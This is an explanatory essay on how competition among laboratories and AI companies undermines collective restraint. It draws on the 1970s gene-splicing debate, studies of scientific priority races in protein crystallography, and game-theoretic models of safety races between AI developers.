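# Competitive pressure among research institutions and its effect on collective restraint

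## What is competitive pressure between research institutions, and what does it put at risk?

Competitive pressure among research institutions leads them to proceed with work they would otherwise delay, because they expect to lose funding, prestige, staff or position to rivals if they wait. It matters most where the work may be dangerous. A laboratory that expects a rival to go ahead has a reason to go ahead too, even if its own scientists want more time to study the hazard. Biologists argued about this in the 1970s, when they first learned to splice genes from different species, and people at companies building advanced artificial intelligence (AI) argue about it now.

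The biochemist Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University faced a choice of this kind in 1971. The group studied SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in laboratory animals. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in the group, planned to put SV40 genes into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. When she described the plan at a summer course that June, her teacher Robert Pollack contacted Berg and insisted that the experiment stop, because the bacteria might carry a cancer-causing gene into the population. Mertz dropped the experiment. Berg at first saw no real danger, but that winter he suspended the whole line of work.

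Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, describes how the halt left an opening for Stanley Cohen, a geneticist down the hallway at Stanford, and Herbert Boyer, a biochemist at the University of California, San Francisco. They took a technique that Mertz had helped invent, applied it to nonviral DNA, and by March 1973 had gotten spliced DNA to replicate in bacteria. By October, John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had worked with them to clone frog genes. Berg learned of it only afterwards and was upset because his group had lost priority, the credit given to whoever publishes a discovery first.

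Cohen and Boyer did not run the SV40 experiment that Berg had given up, so in their case Berg's halt lost him credit but made no one less safe. However, according to Time's *Doomsday*, an account of the gene-splicing debate, some of the scientists who later wrote to request the materials were planning the same kind of tumour-virus implant. "I was really shocked," Berg recalled. A laboratory weighing such a halt has to consider that a rival may take the credit and that somebody may run the dangerous experiment anyway.

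### Gene splicing and its safeguards

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. Mertz and her colleague Ronald Davis published a method for making it in 1972, and part of the worry was that the method was easy. One enzyme cuts two DNA molecules, leaving ends that stick to each other, and a second enzyme seals the join. The experimenter can then attach the foreign piece to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium copies along with its own. Each bacterium that takes up the ring grows into a colony of identical copies, called a clone.

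Nobody knew what the new organisms would do. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, biologists feared that harmless microbes might acquire antibiotic resistance, the ability to make toxins, or cancer-causing genes. Many of the researchers were biochemists, who thought of viruses as chemical reagents and had never learned a microbiologist's precautions. After a first safety conference in January 1973, Berg had his staff tested. All of them carried antibodies against SV40, a sign of exposure, although Yi records no illness among them.

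The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that pays for much of the country's medical research, funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects. It could therefore press laboratories to follow its rules without a law, by withdrawing funding from those that ignored them. The NIH guidelines of 1976 assigned each type of experiment a containment level, which set the laboratory safeguards required. P1 meant standard practice, P2 added a few precautions such as avoiding aerosols, P3 put the whole laboratory under negative air pressure, and P4 required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. A second scale, EK1 to EK3, graded the bacteria. EK2 required a weakened strain of which, on average, only one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

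Such safeguards take time as well as money. In Harvard University's profile *Tom Maniatis*, the molecular biologist, who cloned mammalian genes under strict containment at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), recalls that forgetting a pipette meant undressing and passing everything through the steriliser again. A laboratory that accepts such delays falls a little further behind each week if a rival works without them.

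### Four channels

Competitive pressure acts most plainly through money. At the 1973 conference, Francis Black of the Yale University School of Medicine said that safety precautions would "inevitably reduce the number of grants available". Black was describing a general cost of caution, which becomes competitive pressure when a careful applicant expects the grant to go to a less careful one. Private investors can create the same pressure. Boyer founded Genentech with the venture capitalist Robert Swanson in April 1976, and within months it received $100,000 from a venture capital firm. The company spent the money on cloning the insulin gene while groups at San Francisco and Harvard pursued the same goal.

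The second laboratory to report a finding gets little credit for it, so even a short pause can lose a laboratory the credit. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), banned recombinant DNA research within the city until the following February. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that many Harvard professors bitterly resented the ban because scientists elsewhere went on making discoveries. In the spring of 1977 researchers at the University of California reported a discovery that workers in a Harvard laboratory said they could have pursued themselves, though no one can check whether Harvard would have made it first.

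Mcginn (1976) reported in *Nobel Laureate Predicts Exodus Due to DNA Ban* that David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, predicted many leading researchers would leave Cambridge because of the same ban unless the council relented. The chairman of Harvard's biology department replied that he knew of nobody who would. Everett Mendelsohn, a Harvard historian of science, considered the prediction a threat meant to gain leverage over the city's review. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, thought Harvard had hurried to build its containment laboratory because it feared losing top scientists.

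At that point the ban had directly affected one Harvard researcher, Maniatis. "We had everything ready, and we couldn't do anything," he says in the Lasker Foundation's *Following a different track*. James Watson, the director of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, offered him bench space, and Maniatis went. He moved on to Caltech a month after reading that Cambridge had extended the ban, and returned to Harvard only in the 1980s. So the fear had some basis, though one departure was not an exodus. Maniatis also thought the move had helped him, since he had no teaching or administration to distract him at Cold Spring Harbor.

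The fourth channel is patents and market position. Stanford applied for a patent on the Cohen-Boyer technique in November 1974, a few months after both men had signed a public letter asking colleagues to hold off on certain gene-splicing experiments. Niels Reimers, who managed Stanford's technology licensing, had persuaded Cohen by arguing that universities should not leave the profits of basic research to private industry, and he pressed the university to file because the deadline was near. In February 1975 he wrote to a Stanford administrator about the impression the university made by claiming a patent while advising other scientists to "go slow". A patent makes waiting riskier, because the holder can charge latecomers to use a method or bar them from using it. Morrow, whom the application did not name as an inventor, objected for this reason and insisted that other scientists must be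 free to do the research.

### Universities, public laboratories and companies

These channels affect some institutions more than others. A university competes mainly for credit and people, and the two are linked because a department that publishes first attracts better students and staff, who then win the grants. Much of the pressure on a university comes through individual careers. *Dealing With Experts*, published by Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists, lists what some researchers stood to gain from exploiting discoveries rapidly: publications, appointments, esteem, and eventually a way into business and government. The group opposed much of this research and had reason to present the motive in the worst light, but these incentives are familiar to people who have worked in a laboratory.

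A publicly funded laboratory is accountable to its funder. This exposes it to budget cuts, but it also offers a way to escape competitive pressure, because a single funder can impose the same conditions on all its applicants. None of them then loses a grant to a rival by being careful. The NIH could do this for the laboratories it funded, but not for companies spending their own money.

For a company, investors and customers matter most. Scientific credit matters mainly because it helps attract them, along with staff. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, feels this pressure acutely because models are expensive to train. The company runs thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, adjusting the many numbers that make up the model, called weights, until the model predicts its training data well. It then trains the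 model further by rewarding useful answers and completed tasks. Staff test the model, including for dangerous abilities, and the company decides whether to release it. Most companies sell access over the internet, which they can later restrict or withdraw. Others publish the weights, and no one can recall the copies afterwards.

A developer can hold back at several points. It can put off a larger training run, limit what its own staff do with a finished model, or keep the model from the public. Cancelling a run saves the expense but leaves the developer with a weaker product than its rivals have. If it withholds a finished model, it has already paid for the training and earns nothing from it.

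In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement describing each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, or deliberately limiting how fast the most capable systems advance across all developers. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, added in a personal comment that no actor was willing to stop alone. The signatories are well placed to know, and their agreement across rival firms is some evidence that the pressure is real. But it is still testimony, and it suits the firms rather well, because a company that blames the race for its pace need not explain its own decisions.

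### Halting alone and halting together

Berg's 1971 decision was a unilateral pause, one institution's halt to work regardless of what its rivals do. Collective restraint is an agreement or shared practice by which several rivals delay, limit or give up the same work. A moratorium is a temporary halt to defined work until a stated question is settled. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, the letter signed by Berg, Baltimore, Cohen, Boyer and others, called for one in July 1974. It named the types of experiment and asked scientists to defer them until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards and there was "some resolution of the outstanding questions". The Cambridge ban was also temporary, but it bound only the laboratories of one city, so for Harvard it had much the same effect as pausing alone.

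A laboratory that pauses alone bears the whole loss of grants, credit, staff or sales, but shares the safety benefit with the public. The pause protects its own staff whatever other laboratories do, and Berg held off partly because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe. The public's benefit depends on the other laboratories. Suppose ten of them run the same experiment with the same small chance of an escape. If one stops, the public's risk falls by roughly a tenth, but even that reduction may disappear if a rival expands or hires the people left idle. Where a single success is enough to create the danger, as with a harmful method that anyone can copy once it is published, one laboratory's pause only delays the danger.

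In a joint halt, no party falls behind a rival and the public gets the full reduction in risk, but each party has to rely on the others to keep their word.

For almost a year, Cohen's plasmid, pSC101, was the only one known to be suitable for cloning foreign DNA in *E. coli*, and anyone who wanted to try the technique had to ask a holder for it. Before sending it out, he required recipients to state that they would not put tumour-virus DNA into bacteria with it, create new combinations of antibiotic resistance, or pass the plasmid on. In a memorandum headed *Self-Regulation Re: Molecular Cloning Experiments* (1974), he wrote that, so far as he knew, no one had broken the agreement, although he had no means of enforcing it and knew of a very few scientists who might have been prepared to do hazardous work. The memorandum also argued against outside regulation, so Cohen had an interest in reporting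 that recipients had complied. Still, unlike Berg's pause, the arrangement made other people's access to the technique depend on their restraint, though it could work only while so few people had the plasmid.

### Other reasons to go ahead

Scientists sometimes continue risky work for reasons other than competition. Some are curious, some expect the work to help patients or users, and some have thought about the danger and sincerely consider it small. Mertz took up the SV40 project partly for its possible value to cancer research, and partly because she believed that putting some DNA into *E. coli* was still a long way from changing people's genes. In his speech about grants, Black also argued that even if five or ten people died, this might be a small loss compared with the lives that a cure would save. He gave the two reasons together, so it is hard to say whether grants or saving lives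 motivated him.

The belief that recombinant DNA research carried little risk seems to have been right. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, looked back on hundreds of millions of experiments and found no documented hazard to public health. He concluded that the colleagues who had seen no risk were correct. Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regret it and campaigned against laws to regulate the research, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a history of the European side of the debate. Opposition to restraint is therefore not necessarily a result of competitive pressure. But competitive pressure and the belief that the risk is small can reinforce each other, since a researcher with a career to make has a motive to accept reassuring arguments.

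One way to distinguish rivalry from other motives is to ask what the institution would have done if its rivals had been certain to wait. A laboratory that thinks an experiment is harmless will run it in either case. One that cares only about patients will want the cure soon, but should not much mind which laboratory finds it. Signs of rivalry include a sudden hurry when a competitor comes close, an offer to stop if others stop, and letters or minutes from the time that name the competitor. Explanations that people give years later are weaker evidence, because by then they know the outcome.

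Competitive pressure does not always override restraint. By the summer of 1972, Mertz had spliced molecules that might have made her the first person to demonstrate gene cloning. When someone asked at a meeting that August whether she had put them into *E. coli*, she said she had sterilised them instead.

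## How does the race to publish first change a laboratory's work?

When Mertz sterilised her molecules, she gave up a chance at priority, which scientists award under a convention called the priority rule. Scientists are "scooped" when a rival publishes first on the problem they are working on. In *Race to the Bottom*, the economists Hill and Stein (2025) cite a 1974 survey in which nearly two-thirds of scientists had been scooped at least once, and a third were moderately to very concerned that it would happen to their current work.

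### Why the first finder gets the credit

Basic research produces little that anyone can sell. A company can patent a new drug, but a scientist who works out the shape of a natural protein generally cannot patent it, and anyone can use it once it is published, so credit has to take the place of profit. In a 1957 passage quoted at the start of *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025), the sociologist Robert Merton wrote that property rights in science are "whittled down to just this one": the recognition by others that a scientist had a part in bringing the result into being.

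This explains why finders get credit, but not why the runner-up gets so much less. The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David suggested a reason in 1994. Once one team has published, a second team cannot prove it would have reached the answer without reading the first team's paper. Even if the two worked in parallel and finished a week apart, outsiders have trouble telling an independent discovery from a copy.

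The rule helps discovery a good deal. Scientists get no credit until they publish, so it brings results into the open, where others can build on them. It also encourages scientists to work hard on the problems their colleagues most want solved. But until they publish, they have a reason to keep quiet, and several teams may unknowingly do the same work. Charles Darwin also complained that the custom of attaching the first describer's name to a species put "a premium on hasty and careless work".

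### How long to work before publishing

Hill and Stein modeled that haste. Two scientists may work on the same problem. Each decides how much effort to put into getting started, for instance into growing a protein crystal. More effort raises the chance of success. A scientist who gets started then chooses how long to work before she publishes, a time called the maturation period, *m*. She does not know whether her rival has started or how far the rival has got.

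Longer work improves the quality of the result, *Q(m)*, though each extra month improves it less than the month before. It also gives the rival more time to publish. Let *P* be the project's potential, meaning its value if done perfectly, and let *r* be the rate at which she discounts rewards that come later. The winner receives a share *a* of the project's value and the runner-up a smaller share *b*. If her chance of winning is *π*, she chooses the *m* that makes this expression as large as possible:

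e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × [πa + (1 − π)b]

Suppose a researcher's rival is in the race with probability *g* and, if so, is equally likely to have started at any time from Δ months before her to Δ months after. Each extra month of work then raises her chance of losing by *g*/(2Δ). If Δ is 12 and there is a 50% chance that the rival is racing, another month raises her chance of losing by about two percentage points. If the rival is certainly racing and Δ is six, the increase is more than eight points.

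She should publish when the improvement from a little more time no longer makes up for the risk. When both scientists reason this way, they stop at the point where

Q′(m)/Q(m) = r + g(a − b) / (2Δ × [(1 − g/2)a + (g/2)b])

The left side is the proportional gain in quality from a little more work, and it shrinks as the work goes on. Anything that increases the right side therefore makes both of them publish sooner. The right side is larger when a rival is more likely to exist, when the rival started at nearly the same time, or when the gap between the winner's credit and the runner-up's is wider. Without a rival, *g* is zero, and only her own impatience limits how long she works.

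The project's potential, *P*, does not appear in this condition. Importance alone gives a scientist no reason to hurry, because it raises the rewards for careful and rushed work in the same proportion. But both scientists invest more to get into a promising project, which makes each more likely to face a rival, and that competition makes them hurry. The model therefore predicts that scientists do their least careful work on the problems they consider most important.

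This happens only if scientists agree in advance on which projects are promising, and if quality comes more from steady work than from sudden breakthroughs. The effect should be weaker in a field where nobody knows what will turn out to matter.

### The test on protein structures

Structural biology meets both conditions fairly well. Its researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of large molecules, mostly proteins. They usually crystallize the protein, pass X-rays through the crystal, and adjust a model of the protein's atoms until it fits the resulting X-ray pattern. More time can produce a better crystal and a better fit. Most journals require authors to deposit the finished structure in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive founded in 1971, which records dates and scores each structure for quality. Hardly any other field has an objective score for how well a scientist carried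 out a project, separate from how interesting it was.

Hill and Stein started with 128,876 X-ray structures deposited up to 2018 and narrowed them to 20,434, each the first of its kind. They estimated each structure's potential by predicting how often others would cite the result, based on what a scientist could have known before starting, such as the protein's type, the organism it came from and how many papers already discussed it. The prediction is rough, explaining about 18 per cent of the variation in citation rank. They counted a structure as contested if a second team had deposited the same one before the first team's became public.

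The measure of speed is the time from the X-ray session to the deposit of the structure in the archive. It excludes growing the crystal, which is often the slowest part, so the figures on speed are weaker than those on quality. The quality index combines the sharpness of the X-ray data, the fit between the model and data held back from the fitting, and the share of the protein's building blocks that sit at implausible angles. The archive calculates or checks all three, so authors cannot exaggerate the quality of their own work.

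They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. About 10 per cent of the high-potential structures were in a race, compared with 6 per cent of the low-potential ones. Teams finished the high-potential structures about two and a half months sooner, on projects that typically took 1.8 years from the X-ray session. The quality of the high-potential structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower, roughly the drop from the middle of the field to the bottom quarter.

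Differences in difficulty seem to explain little of why work on important proteins is of lower quality. When Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of the molecule, the gap in quality shrank by only a tenth. Among projects led by the same scientist, work on the more promising proteins was still worse, although the difference in speed was no longer statistically clear.

The structural genomics groups, publicly funded consortia set up to cover as many kinds of protein as possible, provide a better check. They published only 19 per cent of their structures in journals, against 83 per cent for other laboratories, and so had less to gain from being first. If difficulty explained everything, the quality of their work should have fallen just as steeply as a protein's potential rose, but it fell less. Hill and Stein attribute the difference, 0.4 standard deviations of quality and a little over four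 months of work, to competition. The comparison is imperfect, since the consortia used larger teams and worked on smaller, simpler proteins. But on the least promising proteins, both kinds of laboratory produced work of about the same quality, which is hard to explain if ordinary laboratories were just less skilled.

The loss of quality can affect others, such as drug designers, who need a sharp structure to fit a drug to a protein. About 35 per cent of structures from ordinary laboratories fell short of the usual resolution threshold. Later teams made up most of the lost quality, but the first improvement took 3.1 years on average and usually required growing a new crystal and starting almost from scratch.

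Hill and Stein estimated the cost of this repair work since 1971 by multiplying the number of repeated structures by the cost of solving one. The strictest definition of a repeat gives 18,963 structures, or $1.5 billion at $80,000 each. The loosest gives 54,816, or $8.8 billion at $160,000 each. The higher estimate includes every repeat, whether or not it improved on the original, so it is too high if some teams had other reasons to solve a structure again. Neither estimate includes losses from waiting years for a usable structure. Hill and Stein do not conclude that science needs less competition, because rivalry makes people work harder and they did not measure the value of that effort.

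### Cutting corners, and what it means for safety

Archive data cannot show what scientists were thinking, so Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with some early results. They randomly told some that another team was almost certainly working on the same thing, and others that almost certainly nobody else was. Scientists with a rival expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those without one. Those with a rival also planned fewer checks, though a score covering six of them, from repeating key experiments to proofreading, fell by only 3.4 per cent. The drop was between 5 and 10 per cent for repeating experiments and running extra ones.

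A wider version drew 8,237 replies from researchers in ten fields, including ecology, immunology and social psychology. In every field, respondents planned to finish sooner when they had a rival, and in nearly every field they planned fewer checks. However, the scenarios were hypothetical, and at most about one in ten of the scientists contacted replied. Respondents also planned to cut the time by a third but hardly any of the checks, which is odd. They may have meant to work longer hours or drop side questions, or they may have been reluctant to admit to carelessness, even anonymously.

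Hill and Stein cite Melissa Anderson and colleagues' *The Perverse Effects of Competition on Scientists' Work and Relationships* (2007) for reports of worse conduct: secrecy, "quick and dirty experiments", and scientists sabotaging their competitors. Hill and Stein give no figures for how common these are.

None of these results measures safety, because a poor protein structure wastes other scientists' time but is not dangerous. The closest example to a safety failure that Hill and Stein mention is AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine trial, in which the company accidentally gave some volunteers half doses. They think extreme time pressure was the likely cause. But the error mainly damaged confidence in the results, and the pandemic gave the company reason to hurry even without rivals.

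Haste would arguably affect precautions at least as much as quality. In the model, a scientist cuts quality even though this reduces her own credit. She has even less reason to keep a precaution that protects only the public, because it takes time and adds nothing to the paper. Formal models of safety races examine this trade-off directly. But laboratory precautions usually protect the staff too, and a funder can require them, as the NIH did with its containment levels. The university groups that raced to clone the insulin gene worked under such rules, and their conduct is better evidence about safety than the quality of protein structures. Also, the structural biologists were deciding how long to work, and as far as the archive can show, none of them was deciding whether a project was too dangerous to continue.

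### What being scooped costs

Scientists hurry because they expect to lose something if another team publishes first, and they may be wrong. In *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein measured what the losing teams lose. The archive keeps a deposited structure confidential until publication, usually for two to six months. If two teams deposit the same structure before either becomes public, each has finished without seeing the other's result. Between 1999 and 2017 there were 1,611 such races, involving about 5 per cent of all projects. Hill and Stein left out near ties, in which the two structures came out less than two weeks apart.

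In one of these races, a team at Leiden University collected its X-ray data on a protein complex in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. The Irvine team caught up and deposited its structure on 27 March 2013, a week before the Leiden team. Its paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years. The Leiden team's paper reported an essentially identical structure, but it appeared two months later in the *Journal of Molecular Biology* and received 39.

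Across all the races, scooped teams were 2.6 per cent less likely to publish and nearly 20 per cent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. Their papers received 21 per cent fewer citations. The loser therefore still receives about 44 per cent of the two papers' combined citations, whereas in many economic models of such races the loser gets nothing. Winners came from top-50 universities somewhat more often than losers (28 per cent against 22), which could slightly exaggerate the penalty. But the two sides' structures were of almost equal quality, so better science does not seem to explain the gap.

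Scientists who were scooped received 20 per cent fewer citations to their other work over the next five years, and novices received 34 per cent fewer. Reputation also affects the winner's share of citations. A well-known laboratory that publishes before an obscure one receives 65 per cent of the pair's citations, while an obscure laboratory that publishes before a well-known one receives only 46 per cent.

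Hill and Stein then asked structural biologists what they thought the risk was, and 822 replied. The table compares their average answers with the measured figures. The last row is the chance of losing multiplied by the loss of citations.

| | Scientists' estimate | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped between submission and publication | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of still publishing after being scooped | 67% | 85% |
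| Citations lost, compared with the winner | 59% | 21% |
| Expected loss of citations | 0.27 × 0.59 = 16% | 0.03 × 0.21 = 0.6% |

On these numbers, scientists expect to lose about 25 times as much as they do. The calculation leaves out the damage to careers and the danger of losing before a paper is ready to submit. The response rate was 9 per cent, and people who had lost a race may have been more willing to answer. But scientists still appeared too pessimistic when Hill and Stein restricted the data to the races most like the one in their question.

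The 3 per cent figure also describes laboratories that were already hurrying, so it does not show that a laboratory could slow down alone at little risk. One that took an extra six months while its rivals kept up their pace would run a higher risk. Still, scientists act on the risk they perceive. If they overestimate it this badly, part of the pressure comes from a mistake about their rivals, and Hill and Stein suggest that publishing the true odds might ease that pressure.

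### Making it safer to come second

Another remedy is to reduce the penalty for being scooped, much of which seems to come from journals. When Hill and Stein compared winners and losers within the same journal, the gap in citations fell from 21 per cent to 4 per cent. Readers apparently treat the second paper almost as well as the first when it appears in an equally prominent journal, but editors and reviewers are less generous. Leading journals rarely, if ever, accepted a paper that had been scooped before submission, and the scooped papers they did accept were already far along in review when they were scooped.

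Some journals have responded with scoop protection, a promise to judge a paper on its merits even if a rival has just published the same result. In 2017 *eLife* announced that it would not penalise a manuscript because a paper on a similar topic had come out a few weeks or months earlier. Its editors wrote that many of them knew researchers who had rushed to publish "before doing all the necessary controls" for fear of being scooped. *PLOS Biology* made a similar commitment in 2018.

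In the model, such a promise narrows the gap between *a* and *b*, so both scientists should work longer before they publish. Hill and Stein describe the policies but do not test whether scientists slow down in response. One obstacle is that a scientist cannot count on *eLife* accepting her paper. If it refuses, she may have to take a scooped result to a journal that makes no such promise. A journal also cannot bind the committees that decide on jobs and grants.

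Crystallographers once dealt with the problem more directly, through collective restraint. In the early days of the field, a group that announced it had grown crystals of a protein could usually expect others to leave that protein alone. Several groups could still compete to grow the crystals, a stage where success is uncertain and more attempts make it more likely that one group succeeds. That group could then take its time building a model of the protein's structure. The custom depended on a small community that enforced it informally. It broke down as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarcer, and crystallographers now tend to keep their projects secret.

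## When does it pay a laboratory to wait if its rivals may not?

The crystallographers' custom lasted as long as each group could expect the others to respect it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows when that expectation is enough to make a laboratory wait.

Suppose two laboratories are each deciding whether to run a risky experiment now or wait until someone has studied the hazard. Each must choose without knowing what the other will do. If both wait, each gets 3 points. If both proceed, each gets 1. If only one proceeds, it gets 4 and the laboratory that waits gets 0. A laboratory's points cover everything it cares about, such as credit, grants and the safety of its own staff. They include harm to the public only to the extent that the laboratory cares about it.

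The table shows one laboratory's points in this game and in two variations on it.

| This laboratory | Its rival | Original game | Proceeding alone earns only 2 | Original game with a penalty of 2 for proceeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | Waits | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Proceeds | Waits | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Waits | Proceeds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Proceeds | Proceeds | 1 | 1 | −1 |

In the original game, proceeding is always better. If the rival waits, the laboratory gets 4 by proceeding and 3 by waiting. If the rival proceeds, it gets 1 by proceeding and 0 by waiting. Both laboratories reason this way and end up with 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not solve it, because a laboratory that is certain its rival will wait still gains a point by proceeding.

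Now suppose that proceeding alone earns only 2, perhaps because colleagues distrust hasty results. The laboratory then does best by copying its rival. This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. If the rival waits with probability *p*, waiting earns 3*p* on average and proceeding earns 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Waiting is therefore the better choice when *p* is above one half. A laboratory that is 60 per cent sure its rival will wait expects 1.8 points from waiting and 1.6 from proceeding. At 40 per cent it expects 1.2 and 1.4, so it proceeds, even though its view of the danger has not changed.

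In the last column, proceeding alone earns 4 again, but a funder takes 2 points from anyone who proceeds. Waiting is now better whatever the rival does, so the laboratories do not need to trust each other. Any penalty above 1 would be enough if the funder always applied it. If the funder catches only half the offenders, they lose an average of 1 point with a penalty of 2, and waiting no longer has any advantage. The NIH had this kind of power over the laboratories it funded.

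Laboratories that expect to meet again can sometimes keep waiting without a funder. Suppose each waits until the other first proceeds, and then proceeds in every later round. The laboratory that proceeds first gains 1 point in that round and loses 2 in each later one. If the chance of another round is always above one third, the expected loss is larger than the gain, so waiting is the better choice even with the original points. But this requires that each laboratory can find out what the other did.

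### What makes cooperation easier

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield applied this reasoning to AI companies. All three worked at one, OpenAI, at the time. They use "cooperation" to mean that each company maintains an acceptable level of testing and other precautions, and delays or abandons a system that falls short. The companies can still compete in everything else.

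They list five conditions that make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to a number in the example. A company is more willing to cooperate if:

- it has more confidence that its rival will cooperate (*p*);
- it gains more when both hold back (the 3);
- it loses less if it holds back and the rival does not (the 0);
- it gains less by exploiting a rival's restraint (the 4 or the 2);
- it does worse when both are reckless (the 1).

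Small changes can matter a good deal in a stag hunt. Scoop protection, for instance, reduces the loss from coming second. If it raises the payoff for waiting while a rival proceeds from 0 to 0.5, a laboratory needs only a one-in-three chance that its rival will wait, down from one in two. The same change has no effect in the prisoner's dilemma, because proceeding still has the higher payoff whether or not the rival waits.

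Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally compete by dropping safety tests. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulators, courts and customers make unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them. They expect these forces to be weaker for AI. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and a catastrophe could cause more damage than a company could pay for. Very rapid progress would also leave fewer chances to punish a company that stopped cooperating.

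Trust can build on itself, because a company that shows its rivals what it is doing gives them a reason to cooperate, and their cooperation gives it a reason to continue. Trust can also collapse in the same way. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that real companies do not simply choose between two options. A company may neglect safety without meaning to, and its rivals may be unable to tell whether it has broken a vague agreement.

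*The IAEA Solution*, a model of competition between technological powers, describes a bargain that sometimes holds without an enforcer. The party that is behind agrees to give up one kind of technology in exchange for the leader's other discoveries. That party has the most reason to gamble, and the bargain gives it more to gain by waiting.

### More teams and more degrees of caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team can choose any level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Each team also has a capability, drawn at random from between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.

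The winner's safety level then determines the probability that the project succeeds. If it is 0.7, the project has a 70 per cent chance of success and otherwise ends in disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

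In the simplest case nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. There are *n* teams, all choosing the same safety level *s*, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by *μ*. Each extra win is worth *s* × *e*, the difference between succeeding itself and watching a rival succeed. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team was going to win anyway, which costs it the same tiny amount divided by *n*. The teams stop cutting when the two effects balance:

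*s* × *e* / *μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

If the formula gives a value of *s* above 1, the teams choose complete safety. Rivalry is dangerous here because more teams or more enmity lower *s*. A larger *μ* raises it, because differences in skill then matter more and a team gains less by skimping on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also derived formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know every team's. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster for four sets of conditions.

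| Teams | *μ* | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The first two rows show that halving the enmity nearly halves the risk where there was any, and comparing the first and third rows shows how much adding three teams raises it. Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams reduce the risk in one case, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

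Ignorance is the safest condition in every row, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take risks. Under full information, the leader takes risks if the second team is close behind. Full information is usually the most dangerous condition when enmity is high, but it can be safer than partial information when enmity and *μ* are both low, as in the last row.

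### When it helps to know where rivals stand

In that model the team with the highest score always wins, so when two teams are level, the smallest cut in safety decides the race. Research is seldom so predictable. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the model but added luck. Two states compete, and if their scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

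e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A state that leads by 0.1 wins about 52 per cent of the time when *m* is 1 and about 65 per cent when *m* is 6. As *m* grows without limit, the state with the better score always wins and the model becomes the earlier one.

Knowing a rival's capability has two effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, because the one behind has little hope of catching up, while states that discover they are level cut their precautions sharply. The second effect outweighs the first only when small leads are decisive. In the high-enmity case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, public knowledge was safer than private knowledge until *m* reached 6, and more dangerous above that. Complete ignorance was at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability, but few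 real laboratories are that ignorant of their own capability.

They also considered races in which the loser runs dangerous tests too. The risk rises further, because each state bears the burden of its own caution alone while both benefit from it.

In both models a state or team can use information about its rivals only to decide how hard to race. Laboratories that have agreed to hold back also need this information to check that the others are doing the same. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to sustain a slower pace. So rivals who have an agreement may need openness, even though it may be dangerous without one.

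### Mistakes that have nothing to do with rivalry

A dangerous experiment may go ahead even if no laboratory wants to beat another. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagined a group in which everyone cares only about the common good and any member can act alone. Each member estimates, with some error, whether the action would do more good than harm. A harmful action still happens if just one member overestimates its benefits enough to act, which is more likely in a larger group.

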